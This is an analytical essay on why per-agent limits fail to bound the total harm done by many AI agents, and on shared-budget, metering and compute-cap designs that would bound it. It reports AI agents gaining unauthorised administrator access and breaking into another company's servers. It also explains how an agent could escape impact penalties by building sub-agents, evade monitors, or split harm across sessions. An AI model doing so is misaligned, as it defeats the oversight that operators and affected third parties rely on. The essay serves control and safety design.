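N × B is a ceiling on the total harm under three conditions. First, the number of agents is fixed, or at least the operator can't raise it at will. Second, an agent can't draw several allowances under different names, or return under a new name after using up its allowance. Third, the combined harm is no greater than the sum of the separate harms.

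A shop with ten human clerks meets these conditions fairly well. Hiring an eleventh takes weeks, and the manager knows them all by sight. If each of the ten wrongly refunds $40,000 in a day, the shop loses $400,000.

Human life met these conditions only roughly. Raising another adult takes about eighteen years, and few people can pass as two people for long. But multiplying the world's population of about eight billion by the low hundreds of deaths that one person has caused directly gives far more deaths than there are people. That product, N × B, was too large to be what kept people safe. It mattered more that few people wanted to do the worst they could, and that nobody could easily increase the number who did.

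Unlike an allowance, a ban on each agent holds for any number of agents, as long as it never fails. If no agent can open the customer database, a million agents can't copy it. But if 5,000 agents each try 1,000 times to get past a block that fails once in a million attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Agents can also get around a ban by combining their permissions. Suppose one agent can read the database but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the database. If they can communicate, they can leak the data together.

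### Cheap identities

One person can usually create many identities online. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied this problem in peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers work together without a central server. Such a system may store a file on five computers so that no single one can lose or tamper with it. This protects the file only if the five identities belong to five different participants. If one attacker invented all five, which is called a Sybil attack, he holds every copy.

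Douceur argues that, without a trusted authority, two participants can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something one of them could not do alone. For example, the system could give each participant a puzzle that takes the weakest participant's computer all the time allowed. But an attacker with ten times that computing power could pass as ten participants.

Timing matters even more, because unless everyone has to solve a puzzle at the same time, the attacker can solve one under the first name, reuse the same computer for the second, and so on without limit. This is the problem of successors again. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve it either. If a newcomer needs five participants to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

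Douceur concludes that these attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. An authority can prevent them by certifying that each identity belongs to a different participant.

Douceur's concern was redundancy, but a spending limit on each identity fails for the same reason. If a service offers one free trial per account, anyone who can open accounts for free gets unlimited trials. A thousand AI instances with enough chips would pass Douceur's test without pretending to be distinct, because they really can solve a thousand puzzles at once. Their principal would then collect a thousand allowances.

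### Processes and their children

Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets a running program, or process, start other processes, which can start more. An administrator can cap each process at, for example, 60 seconds of processor time or 1 gigabyte of memory. A new process inherits its parent's caps but not its parent's usage, so its processor time is counted from zero. A process with one second left can start a child that gets its own 60 seconds, and the child can do the same. Ten children can together use 10 gigabytes of memory without any of them exceeding the 1-gigabyte cap.

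The extreme case is a fork bomb, a program that only starts copies of itself. Each copy uses very little, but the copies multiply until the computer stops responding. Linux has long let administrators limit how many processes one user may run, which stops most fork bombs. Limiting the number of processes makes N × B a real ceiling, but often a very high one, since a user with 1,000 processes of 1 gigabyte each could still use a terabyte.

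Engineers at Google began working on a better solution in 2006, and Linux adopted it in 2008 under the name control groups. An administrator puts a process in a group and sets limits for the whole group. Any process it starts, directly or through other processes, begins in the same group, and Linux adds up the memory they all use. Linux kills a process in the group if the group reaches its memory limit and Linux can't free any memory. If the group already has its maximum number of processes, the next attempt to start one fails. Groups can contain smaller groups, whose use also counts against the larger group's limit, so a process can divide its allowance among its children but can't enlarge it.

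Control groups still leave gaps. They limit the rate at which a group uses processor time, for example to half of one processor, but not the total it uses over the years. They also count a new process in the group of the process that started it. If a process has a scheduling service in another group run a command later, Linux won't count that command toward the first process's group. OpenAI's agents similarly handed work to agents they had not started.

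### A privacy budget that refilled every day

Data privacy researchers have proved how the harm adds up. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, protects the people in a database by adding random noise to the database's answers. A number called ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy. Adding or removing any one person's data can change the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

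The composition theorem states that the losses from k answers add up at most like this:

total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The theorem holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. In a more advanced version, the total grows roughly with the square root of k when each ε is small, but there is a small probability that the guarantee fails. In both versions, the total keeps growing with k.

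A limit on the loss from each answer is therefore not enough. Suppose a hospital reports how many of its patients have a disease, and adds new random noise of about 10 to each answer. One answer reveals almost nothing about any patient. But someone who asks 10,000 times and averages the answers reduces the error to about 0.1. If they do the same for all the patients except one, the difference between the two averages reveals whether that patient has the disease.

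The hospital can fix this with a privacy budget. It sets a total ε, subtracts the ε used by each answer, and stops answering when none is left. Everyone who might pool their answers has to share one budget, because otherwise ten people could each use up a full budget and combine what they learned.

Apple used differential privacy to collect information such as which emojis people type. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software on Mac computers. They found that each piece of data a computer sent had an ε of only 1 or 2, but that the software allowed a total of up to 16 across four kinds of data and renewed this allowance every day.

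An ε of 16 allows a factor of almost nine million, and after thirty days the worst-case total ε would be 480. Apple disputed the study's conclusions, saying in part that it does not link a person's different reports. If nobody can link them, the real privacy loss is much smaller than the sum. But Apple's aggregate limit covered only one day. Over a longer period, the limit is the daily allowance times the number of days, just as a limit on each agent is multiplied by the number of agents.

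### Knight Capital's missing total

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders for shares. Its automated router was supposed to divide each one into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. Over about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the findings of the SEC, the US securities regulator (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $115 per trade.

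The fault was in old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code originally included a counter that added up the shares the child orders had traded and stopped sending more once the parent order was complete. The counter was, in effect, an aggregate limit on each parent order's child orders. In 2005 Knight moved it to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. Seven years later, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders sent to the missed server activated that code. Without the counter, the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

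Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. Checking the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Comparing the total going into the router with the total coming out would have caught the fault quickly.

Even so, not every limit at Knight held while the total grew. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven good servers,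 which activated the old code on those as well.

The law already required Knight to limit the total of its orders. The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in 2011, required brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight had no such automatic threshold for the firm as a whole. It agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

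The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how such a limit has to work. The broker must reject an excessive order before it reaches an exchange. Sending the order and immediately trying to cancel it doesn't comply, because the exchange might carry it out first. A broker may set a smaller limit for each exchange, as long as these add up to the customer's overall limit. In this case the separate limits do cap the total, because the broker knows how many exchanges there are and has divided the overall limit among them.

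Some brokers still let separate limits add up to more than they intended. *Market Access Controls*, from the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes firms that unwittingly multiplied a customer's limit by giving the customer several accounts, user IDs or trading platforms. One firm had given certain traders' IDs at an affiliated company hundreds of millions of dollars of buying power each, and several billion combined. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also criticises firms for relying too heavily on separate control systems without considering them together.

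Even a correct total includes only the activity that the rule counts. According to SEC staff, a broker has to reduce a customer's remaining allowance only for securities orders sent to exchanges and similar trading systems. The customer's futures trades don't reduce it, although the broker should consider them when setting the limit.

### An agent that builds another agent

AI theorists have met a more abstract version of the problem. One proposal for making a powerful agent safe is to reward it for completing its task but penalise it for having a large impact on the world. *Attainable utility preservation*, a method that the AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed, measures impact by how much the agent's own power changes. In a simple form, the agent tries to maximise

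task reward − w × |V(now) − V(baseline)|

Here V is how well the agent could achieve some other goal if it tried, the baseline is what would have happened if it had done nothing, and w is the weight of the penalty. An agent that seized a power station to finish its task faster could also pursue many other goals better than before, so it would receive a large penalty.

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) argues that an agent can escape the penalty by building a sub-agent. V measures only what the original agent could achieve, so the sub-agent can become very powerful without directly affecting the penalty. Suppose the sub-agent seizes the power station and does the task, and is also built to hold the original agent back just enough to keep V at the baseline. The penalty is then zero. The sub-agent may never have to restrain the original agent,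 because V depends on what would happen if the original agent tried to pursue the other goal.

Whether this trick works depends on the baseline with which the penalty compares the present. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing on its latest step, a sub-agent can neutralise every kind of penalty that Armstrong considers. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, a sub-agent can mostly neutralise a penalty on the agent having too much power, but not one that measures changes in the world without referring to the agent. This last penalty resembles an aggregate limit because it applies to the result no matter which agent produced it.

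Some readers replied that building a powerful sub-agent would trigger the penalty, because the original agent could have used it to pursue the other goal. Armstrong answered that a clever enough agent could build the sub-agent so that it gave no help with that goal. Another reply relied on the assumption that building many sub-agents is impossible or slow. That was reasonable for an agent that had to design its helpers from scratch, but not for one that can start a copy of itself in seconds.

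An obvious fix is to count a sub-agent's power as part of the original agent's power, but then somebody has to define "sub-agent". People have the same difficulty assigning responsibility. For example, whether parents are to blame when their child breaks a vase depends on the child's age and much else. Counting everyone's power would avoid the need for a definition, but it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

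Armstrong's argument is about idealised agents that optimise a precise formula, so it is weak evidence about how current agents will behave. It is better evidence that a limit on each agent leaves a gap. An agent could exploit that gap without seeking power for its own sake, because creating a sub-agent may be the easiest way to complete its task.

### What limits on single agents are good for

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that developers build large systems out of many specialised agents and restrict what each one can know, do and spend. They accept that this may give less general ability for the same computing power, but think the trade-off is worthwhile.

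One benefit is that a failure stays small. An agent that can read private data, open untrusted web pages and message anyone is dangerous, because hidden instructions on a web page could make it send the data to a stranger. If developers divide these permissions among several agents, the same instructions can do much less harm. More generally, Hyland and colleagues want to separate knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposing an action from approving it.

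Narrow agents are also easier to test, and it's easier to trace a loss to one of them. A tester can check whether a refund agent ever issues more than $500, but can't check everything an unrestricted agent might do. When one agent passes work to another, the operator can record, check or stop the exchange. If a thousand agents share one login and money goes missing, it may be hard to tell which agent took it. With separate accounts, the operator can see which account the loss came from and stop that agent while the rest keep running.

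Hyland and colleagues don't claim that these limits are enough. They acknowledge that useful and dangerous abilities are often hard to separate, and that a coordinating agent with unrestricted access would bring back the dangers of a single powerful agent. They also note that extra agents make a system more robust only if the agents fail independently, and shared training can keep them from doing so. In an appendix, they call it "insufficient" to reason only about individual agents' abilities and goals, because groups may coordinate to get past safeguards designed for single models. They want evaluations and guardrails at several levels.

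A ceiling on each agent can also give a monitor more chances to detect a theft before it is complete, though Hyland and colleagues don't make this argument. Suppose a monitor detects one wrongful payment in a hundred. A thief whose agent has no ceiling can take $5 million in one payment, and the monitor has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If no agent can take more than $1,000, the thief needs at least 5,000 payments to take the same amount. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, it will first detect a wrongful payment after about a hundred payments on average, when the thief has taken about $100,000.

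This helps only if the operator can then stop all the agents involved, not just the one the monitor caught. It doesn't help if all 5,000 agents pay at the same moment, or if the monitor misses every payment. The ceiling is therefore useful mainly when a monitor or a person watches the whole group.

A limit on each agent helps some people even if nobody limits the total harm. If a bank stops each customer's agent from losing more than $1,000, an error that affects 5,000 customers could still cost $5 million. But most households can cope with a $1,000 loss, though very few could cope with losing their savings. When the harm to each victim grows faster than the amount lost, spreading the same total loss over more people can prevent a great deal of suffering.

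### Does it follow that something must bound the sum?

A limit on each agent is not enough if harm adds up across agents, each agent can do at least some harm, a principal can freely start new agents or successors, and we want a guarantee that holds whatever the agents do. Under these assumptions, something has to limit the total harm, either directly or by limiting both the number of agents and the harm each can do.

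A limit on total harm may already exist without anyone designing it. The refund clerk's thousand copies can't lose more money than the shop's account holds, and a shared database can be lost only once. If limits like these are low enough and can't easily change, an operator may only need to add a limit on each agent.

Requiring a guarantee for the worst case may also be too strict for agents that do varied work and that no one is trying to attack. Insurers don't hold enough money to pay every customer at once, and a company with 5,000 agents will very rarely see all of them lose $1,000 in the same month. If the agents' failures were independent, the average loss plus a reasonable margin would be a better guide than N × B. This argument is weaker for copies of one model, because they share flaws, and weaker still when an attacker sets out to exploit such a flaw.

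A limit on total harm is not always enough either. It would not prevent a bank run, because no harm is counted until the bank is already out of cash. The bank would have to limit something it can count earlier, such as the total that all the agents may withdraw in an hour.

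## Can a shared budget bound what all the agents do together?

A bank could cap the total that its customers' agents withdraw in an hour, and the same cap would apply however many agents there were. A shared budget works the same way for agents that start other agents. The operator sets one allowance at the outset, and every agent and sub-agent has to draw on it, so starting another agent divides the allowance without increasing it.

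### The conservation rule

Every agent follows the same rule, known as conservation:

own spending + everything it grants to its sub-agents ≤ its own grant

The agents form a tree, with the first agent at the top and each sub-agent below the agent that started it. The total is limited because an agent and all the agents below it together spend no more than that agent's grant.

An agent with no sub-agents grants nothing, so the rule keeps its own spending within its grant and the claim holds. Now take an agent that has sub-agents, and suppose the claim already holds for each of them. Then

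total for the agent and all below it
= own spending + totals for its sub-agents and all below them
≤ own spending + grants to its sub-agents
≤ its own grant

The third line follows from the claim about the sub-agents, and the fourth from the rule. Repeating this step from the bottom of the tree upward proves the claim for the first agent, so all the agents together spend no more than the first grant. This proof by induction works for a finite tree of any size.

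Each check involves only one agent, its grant and its direct sub-agents, so an operator can know the most that all the agents together can spend without knowing how many are running. But the rule has to hold for every agent, because a single agent that can grant more than it has breaks the limit for the whole tree.

Suppose each agent starts three more, three levels deep. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each gets a fresh allowance of 100 units, they can spend 4,000 units. With a shared budget, the first agent might keep 10 of its 100 units and grant 30 to each of its three sub-agents, which divide their grants in turn:

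| Level | Agents | Total with fresh allowances | Shared budget: grant to each | Shared budget: kept by each | Total with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Level 1 | 3 | 300 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Level 2 | 9 | 900 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Level 3 | 27 | 2,700 | 2 | 2 | 54 |
| All | 40 | 4,000 | | | 100 |

A fourth level would add 81 agents. The total with fresh allowances would rise to 12,100 units, and the total with a shared budget would still be 100. If an agent needs at least one unit to do anything, the budget also limits the number of working agents to 100.

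### Costs that arrive after the call

Four designs from 2026 apply this rule to AI agents. Ye and Tan (2026) published the first, *Agent Contracts*, in January. It begins with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had given the system a budget. Ye and Tan compared eight major frameworks for building agents and found that all could limit an agent's iterations or running time, but none had a conservation rule for delegated budgets.

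In Ye and Tan's design, each agent has a contract that sets a time limit and separate budgets for resources such as tokens, web searches and money. An agent that starts workers writes a contract for each, and the workers' budgets have to fit within its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent as a reserve. When a worker finishes, any unspent budget goes back into a common pool for the others.

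In a test of budget conservation on 50 research topics, three agents shared 100,000 tokens, and the grants never added up to more than that total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor gets the token count for a model call only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one from going over budget.

This makes the limit depend on the number of agents again. If 1,000 agents each have a call under way when their budgets run out, and each call can cost up to $2, together they can overspend by up to $2,000. An operator can prevent this by capping the length of each call and deducting its maximum cost from the budget before the call starts.

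In another experiment, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. With contracts, the agents used 90 per cent fewer tokens, and the number varied far less between problems. They solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without contracts, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that contracts prevent waste, but the experiment hardly tested the token limit, because the agents with contracts used an average of only about 3,500 tokens out of a budget of 50,000. Most of the saving probably came from telling the agents about their budget and allowing them three rounds of revision instead of six.

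*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, May 2026) moves the budget check to before the work starts. Its system decides which agents a programming job needs, adds up the budgets in the plan, and rejects the plan if the total exceeds the budget originally granted. It checks six quantities separately: iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs.

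In one worked example, a coordinating agent has 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens. It gives all 100 calls and 160,000 tokens to its three sub-agents (a researcher, a coder and a tester). The plan passes, but it leaves the coordinator with 340,000 tokens and no tool calls. A group can therefore run out of one resource while it has plenty of another.

Talluri and colleagues also prove that retries can't break the limit, since a failed attempt and its repetition draw on the same grant. Their proof assumes that each tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget. If the amounts vary at random, the guarantee holds only on average, or with high probability if no single step can use too much. Each budget check takes less than a millionth of a second. Most of their experiments measured how well the system chose its agents, on a stand-in for a real coding environment, so support for the budget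 guarantee comes from the proof. An agent that starts an unplanned helper partway through would need a new check at that point.

### A ceiling on damage

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) budgets for damage as well as resources. Each session has six ceilings, including ones on compute cost, irreversible effects and cumulative "blast radius", a score for how much damage an agent's actions could do. A gateway outside the model checks every action against the ceilings and the session's earlier actions. The gateway ignores anything the model writes about its own permissions, so the model can't get an action approved by claiming that it's allowed.

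Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never grows along a chain of delegation. A sub-agent can't have a higher ceiling than its parent, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's ceiling. This is weaker than conservation, because it covers each chain separately and doesn't add up the damage from sub-agents working in parallel.

Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 2 and has used 0.5, leaving 1.5. By default, Muruaga sets each sub-agent's ceiling at 70 per cent of its parent's, which here is 1.4. Each sub-agent also inherits the 0.5 already used, so it has 0.9 left. That is less than the parent's 1.5, but ten such sub-agents have 9 between them. A gateway could prevent this by keeping one running total for the whole session, though the theorem doesn't require it to.

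Muruaga mostly tested another part of the design, which forbids dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending email outside the company. On a public set of simulated attacks, the design blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4 per cent of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because each of these needed only one action of a kind the agent had permission to take. Muruaga tested the ceilings in a small number of purpose-built scenarios. In one, an agent with a ceiling of two transfers attempted a third, and the gateway refused it. The ceilings worked as programmed, but the tests don't establish how to choose them.

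### Lost, repeated and late messages

Returning unspent allowances to a pool is safe only if the agent that held them can no longer spend them. In October, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) showed how agents can otherwise exceed their budget. A coordinator has permission for two payments and grants one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its unit and lets B spend it. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, even though the grants never added up to more than two.

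Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. A coordinator that has heard nothing can't tell whether the payment never happened or whether it happened and the confirmation is late. In Zhu and Wang's design, the passing of time alone therefore never frees an allowance. Before an agent acts, the system reserves the most that the action could cost. Once the request may have gone out, that amount stays charged until a signed receipt shows the actual cost, or a signed proof shows that the action didn't happen and no longer can. If neither ever arrives, an administrator can write the amount off for good. At every moment,

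available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = first grant

Repeated messages have a simpler fix. Each request has its own key, and if a gateway receives the same key twice, it performs the action only once.

Zhu and Wang also deal with agents that have more than one parent. For example, two branches of a project might both pass their remaining allowance to the same reviewer. If both allowances trace back to the same units, adding them together would wrongly increase the total budget. The system therefore tracks where each unit came from and counts it only once.

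This protection makes the system less useful when connections fail. Suppose two groups of agents lose contact while one unit of the budget remains. If each group must be able to spend that unit without asking the other, sometimes both will. Zhu and Wang prove that the only way to prevent this is to assign the unit to one group in advance. The other group may then have to stop work, even if the first never uses the unit.

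They checked the design in two ways. A program explored all 16,592 states that a small abstract version, with two units and two workers, could reach, and none exceeded the budget. They also ran ten scenarios on a working prototype, killing one of its programs nine times at awkward moments, and again found no violation. When they changed the design to refund allowances after a timeout, it overspent as they had predicted. The tests used scripted events in place of AI agents, which is a reasonable way to test bookkeeping but shows little about agents that try to get around the limits. Only the abstract version covered transfers of allowance between stores of records.

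### Spending and harm

All four designs can count tokens, calls or money fairly exactly. That is enough for the copies of the refund clerk, because the harm they do is itself a sum of money. For other kinds of harm, the best that a spending budget can promise is

total harm ≤ budget × the most harm that one unit of spending can do

The last factor can be enormous. A command that deletes a database might take twenty tokens. The 100,000 tokens that Ye and Tan gave their three research agents would be enough for 5,000 such commands, and a tenth of that budget would be enough for 500. No token budget large enough for useful work would prevent the deletion. Token budgets offer more protection against harm that takes sustained effort, such as a long search for flaws in a bank's software, but this protection weakens as models improve, because they can do more with the same budget.

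A budget for irreversible actions comes closer to counting harm. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent that repairs faults may make at most 20 changes to a live system. If the whole group of agents shares those 20 changes, adding sub-agents doesn't raise the limit. An operator could set such a budget very low without slowing down agents that mainly read and write drafts.

But this budget still counts actions, so an email to one customer uses one unit, and so does an email that sends the entire customer list to a stranger. The count limits the total harm only if something else limits how much harm each action can do. If each refund is at most $500, a shared budget of 200 refunds caps the loss at $100,000, so the shop's old rule for single approvals becomes useful again.

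Counting irreversible actions also misses harm from actions that somebody could undo but doesn't. A wrong dose in a hospital's records takes seconds to correct, but it can kill a patient before anyone corrects it. A reversible action can also become irreversible. For example, a deleted file is recoverable only as long as a backup exists.

Zhu and Wang's design can hold several budgets at once, including one in "risk units", and agents can't exchange one kind for another without separate permission. An agent that has saved money therefore can't decide on its own to use the savings to take more risks. Somebody still has to decide how many risk units each action uses.

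### Who would set the harm values?

In Muruaga's design, the organisation that deploys the agents assigns each resource a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope measures how many people or systems an action could affect, and sensitivity measures how confidential the data is. With these default weights, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72, an email to an outsider 0.78 and a company's main database 0.88.

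These scores put the resources in a plausible order, but adding them up gives strange results. An agent with a ceiling of 2 could change 14 calendar entries or damage two company databases. It could send two outside emails but not a third, however harmless they were. A database is surely worth more than six calendar entries. Muruaga requires only that a resource that is worse on all three factors never gets a lower score. That rule fixes the order of the scores but doesn't make them proportional to harm, and a cumulative budget needs scores that are at least roughly proportional.

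The size of the error is hard to state. All of Muruaga's benchmarks are synthetic, so none compares the scores with real losses. One suggested way to set the weights of a similar score, which decides when an agent needs human approval, is to have experts rank actions and choose weights that closely reproduce their ranking. The target is a rank correlation of at least 0.8, which still allows the score to put about one pair of actions in ten in the wrong order. Muruaga derives a session's ceiling from the organisation's own analysis of what would damage its business, which may leave out damage to others, such as Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into.

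It is possible to work out what such errors do to the limit. If no action does more than k times the harm that its value indicates, then

total harm ≤ k × budget

If an organisation underestimates some harms by a factor of ten, its budget allows up to ten times as much harm as it thinks. If it counts a harmful action as harmless, the budget doesn't limit the total harm at all. Agents don't choose actions at random, so even random errors in the estimates may not average out. An attacker would look for the actions whose harm is most underestimated. Agents that are only trying to finish their tasks could also come to favour these actions, because they could do more of them before the budget runs out. Copies of one model would tend to find the same underestimated actions.

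Another possible unit is probability. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests that budgets could cover money, time, computing or the probability of an error that nobody can repair. Probabilities suit a shared budget because the chance that at least one of many actions goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true even if the failures are correlated, as when agents share a flaw.

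Such small risks are hard to estimate. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 risky actions a year, and the operator wants the chance of a disaster that year to be at most one in 1,000. The average risk per action must then be at most one in 10 million. To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone, the operator would need about 30 million realistic trials without a failure. A person or model that estimated the risk from experience would have little to check the estimate against, and would probably make the same mistake for every similar action.

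Foster also points out that stopping an agent after it exceeds a limit can be too late if it has already done something irreversible, so harm values have to be forecasts. A bill can correct a cost estimate a minute later, but the harm from a leaked document may take years to emerge. This is a problem for Zhu and Wang's method, which reserves the maximum charge before each action. They accept that their guarantee doesn't apply where nobody can enforce a maximum, as with an email to a stranger, which unlike a refund has no known maximum harm.

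### What the proofs assume

Even a limit on money or tokens holds only if every action goes through the meter. Zhu and Wang make this one of their nine assumptions, and they exclude anything an agent does with credentials that bypass the gateway. OpenAI's agents had such credentials for Hugging Face. Once the agents' code was running on Hugging Face's servers, a meter at OpenAI could not have counted everything the code did there.

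The agents must also be unable to tamper with the meter. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't compromise the gateway or its records, and Zhu and Wang trust the gateway and the stores that hold the allowances. This assumption is hard to meet when the agents are good at breaking into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents twice gained administrator access to an internal service that they were only supposed to use.

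Agents must also be unable to get resources from elsewhere. An agent that earns money, steals computing power or signs up for free trials has more resources than the first grant provided. It might also persuade an agent with a different budget to do some of its work. The conservation rule would still hold for each tree of agents, but the combined total would depend on how many trees there were.

Some harm also continues without further spending from the budget. An agent could write and release a program that copies itself onto other people's computers, as the Morris worm did, and then do nothing more. The budget would count only the writing and the release, so the harm value of the release would have to include everything the program might go on to do.

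### Budgets that renew

The proof covers only one initial grant, but most real budgets renew. A company might allow its agents $100,000 a day, or give them a new budget for each session. Muruaga sets the ceilings when a session starts. In one test, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in the next, because the system checked for forbidden combinations only within a session. Someone who can open new sessions at will could similarly get around the damage ceilings by spreading the harm across sessions.

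As with Apple's daily privacy allowance, if a budget of B renews every period, the limit becomes

total after n periods ≤ n × B

A daily budget limits the rate of spending, but the total can keep growing until the renewals stop. At $100,000 a day, agents can lose $36.5 million in a year and $365 million in ten years without exceeding their budget. They can also lose $200,000 within minutes by spending one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. An operator can prevent such bursts by limiting spending in any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day, but the most the agents can lose in a year stays about the same.

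A rate limit may be enough for a shop if it can afford the daily loss and somebody checks the accounts. Suppose the shop reviews its refunds once a week and always catches a fault when it does. A daily limit of $100,000 then caps the loss from any one fault at $700,000. Without the review, the losses would continue. A rate limit is much less reassuring when the harm is permanent, because agents limited to causing one death a month could still cause 120 deaths in ten years.

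People's working time was a budget of this kind, renewed each day until they retired or died. A daily budget limits what a group of agents can do each day, but not in total. To limit both, the operator can set a second budget for the whole life of the system and draw every daily allowance from it. The conservation rule then applies across days as well as across agents, because the daily allowances can't add up to more than the lifetime budget.

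With a shared budget of $100,000 a day and $1 million in total, agents that use the full daily amount must stop after ten days. Somebody then has to decide whether they should continue. If that person approves every request for another million, the lifetime budget only limits how fast losses can grow, and that rate depends on how often the person approves more.

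## Can limits on computing power, copies or running time replace the human limits?

A budget caps what agents spend but lets their number grow. Human bodies limited harm by making workers scarce. A shop that wanted a second clerk had to find a second person. Some proposals would make AI agents scarce too, by limiting the chips they run on, the number of copies, or how long each copy runs. A more radical idea is to build AI that nobody can copy.

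### Chips in place of bodies

Every token a model writes takes computation, and a chip can do only so much per second. For all the instances on a given set of chips,

instances × tokens per second each × operations per token ≤ chips × operations per second per chip

The largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 810 billion operations to generate each token, two for each of its weights. If a chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it can generate about 120 tokens a second, and 10,000 such chips can generate about 1.2 million. That is enough for 25,000 instances generating 50 tokens a second each, or 250,000 generating 5.

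A ceiling on chips therefore limits the work of all the agents together, and nobody has to count them. Sub-agents and successors can't get around it as long as they run on the same chips. An agent that broke into its operator's systems might raise its own software budget, but it couldn't add a chip. (It might still take over somebody else's.)

Chips are also much easier to track than files. Each one is in a single place, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made the advanced kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. One is a registry that tracks every chip from the factory to its destruction. In another, the chip replies to coded messages from servers at known locations. The reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less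 than $1 million over several years.

But a ceiling on chips limits only the rate of work, as a daily budget does. The 10,000 chips could write about 39 trillion tokens this year and the same number next year. To limit the total, something has to count each chip's operations and stop it when it has used up its allowance.

### Meters that nobody has built

In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits spread across a chip each hold an allowance that shrinks with use. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks logic that the chip needs, and the chip stops working properly until it receives a new coded licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of a leading chip. In another design, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1 per cent of normal performance. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that some chips already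 contain, but owners can access those counters through the chip's built-in software, so this would work mainly for owners who intend to comply.

Ansari rates on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing research, because both are plausible but neither has a working prototype. According to an estimate in the review, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take four more years before enough chips had the feature. Work that began now would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034.

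*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) agrees that enforcement in hardware remains mostly a policy proposal. It also criticises fixed limits on a chip's performance, such as those in American export controls, as useless to a country that wants to run advanced AI. It proposes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows it gradually when necessary. This would prevent much less useful work than a permanent limit, but somebody would have to notice the trouble in time to slow the chips.

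More simply, cloud companies can already cap the chip-hours each customer uses, because they record them for billing. A cap covers all the agents a customer runs at one provider, but not those running on chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could have avoided a reporting rule by dividing its training into 58 runs, each too small to report.

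Existing rules also don't track how many copies of a model are running. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and running more copies doesn't bring a developer closer to that threshold. Ansari finds that nobody has yet worked out a comprehensive way to govern the computing power used for running models, which determines how many copies can run.

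### A ceiling that loosens by itself

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on computing power would allow more work each year, because developers keep finding ways to do the same task with less computation. If the computation per task halved every year, a fixed set of chips could do 32 times as many tasks after five years. People's working hours and speed of thought, by contrast, stayed about the same. At that rate, regulators would have to halve the ceiling every year to keep the agents' total output constant, and owners would have to switch off chips they had paid for.

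Small models make it harder to limit harm by limiting computing power. Ansari reports research showing that models far below the usual compute thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt a lot of ordinary academic and business work.

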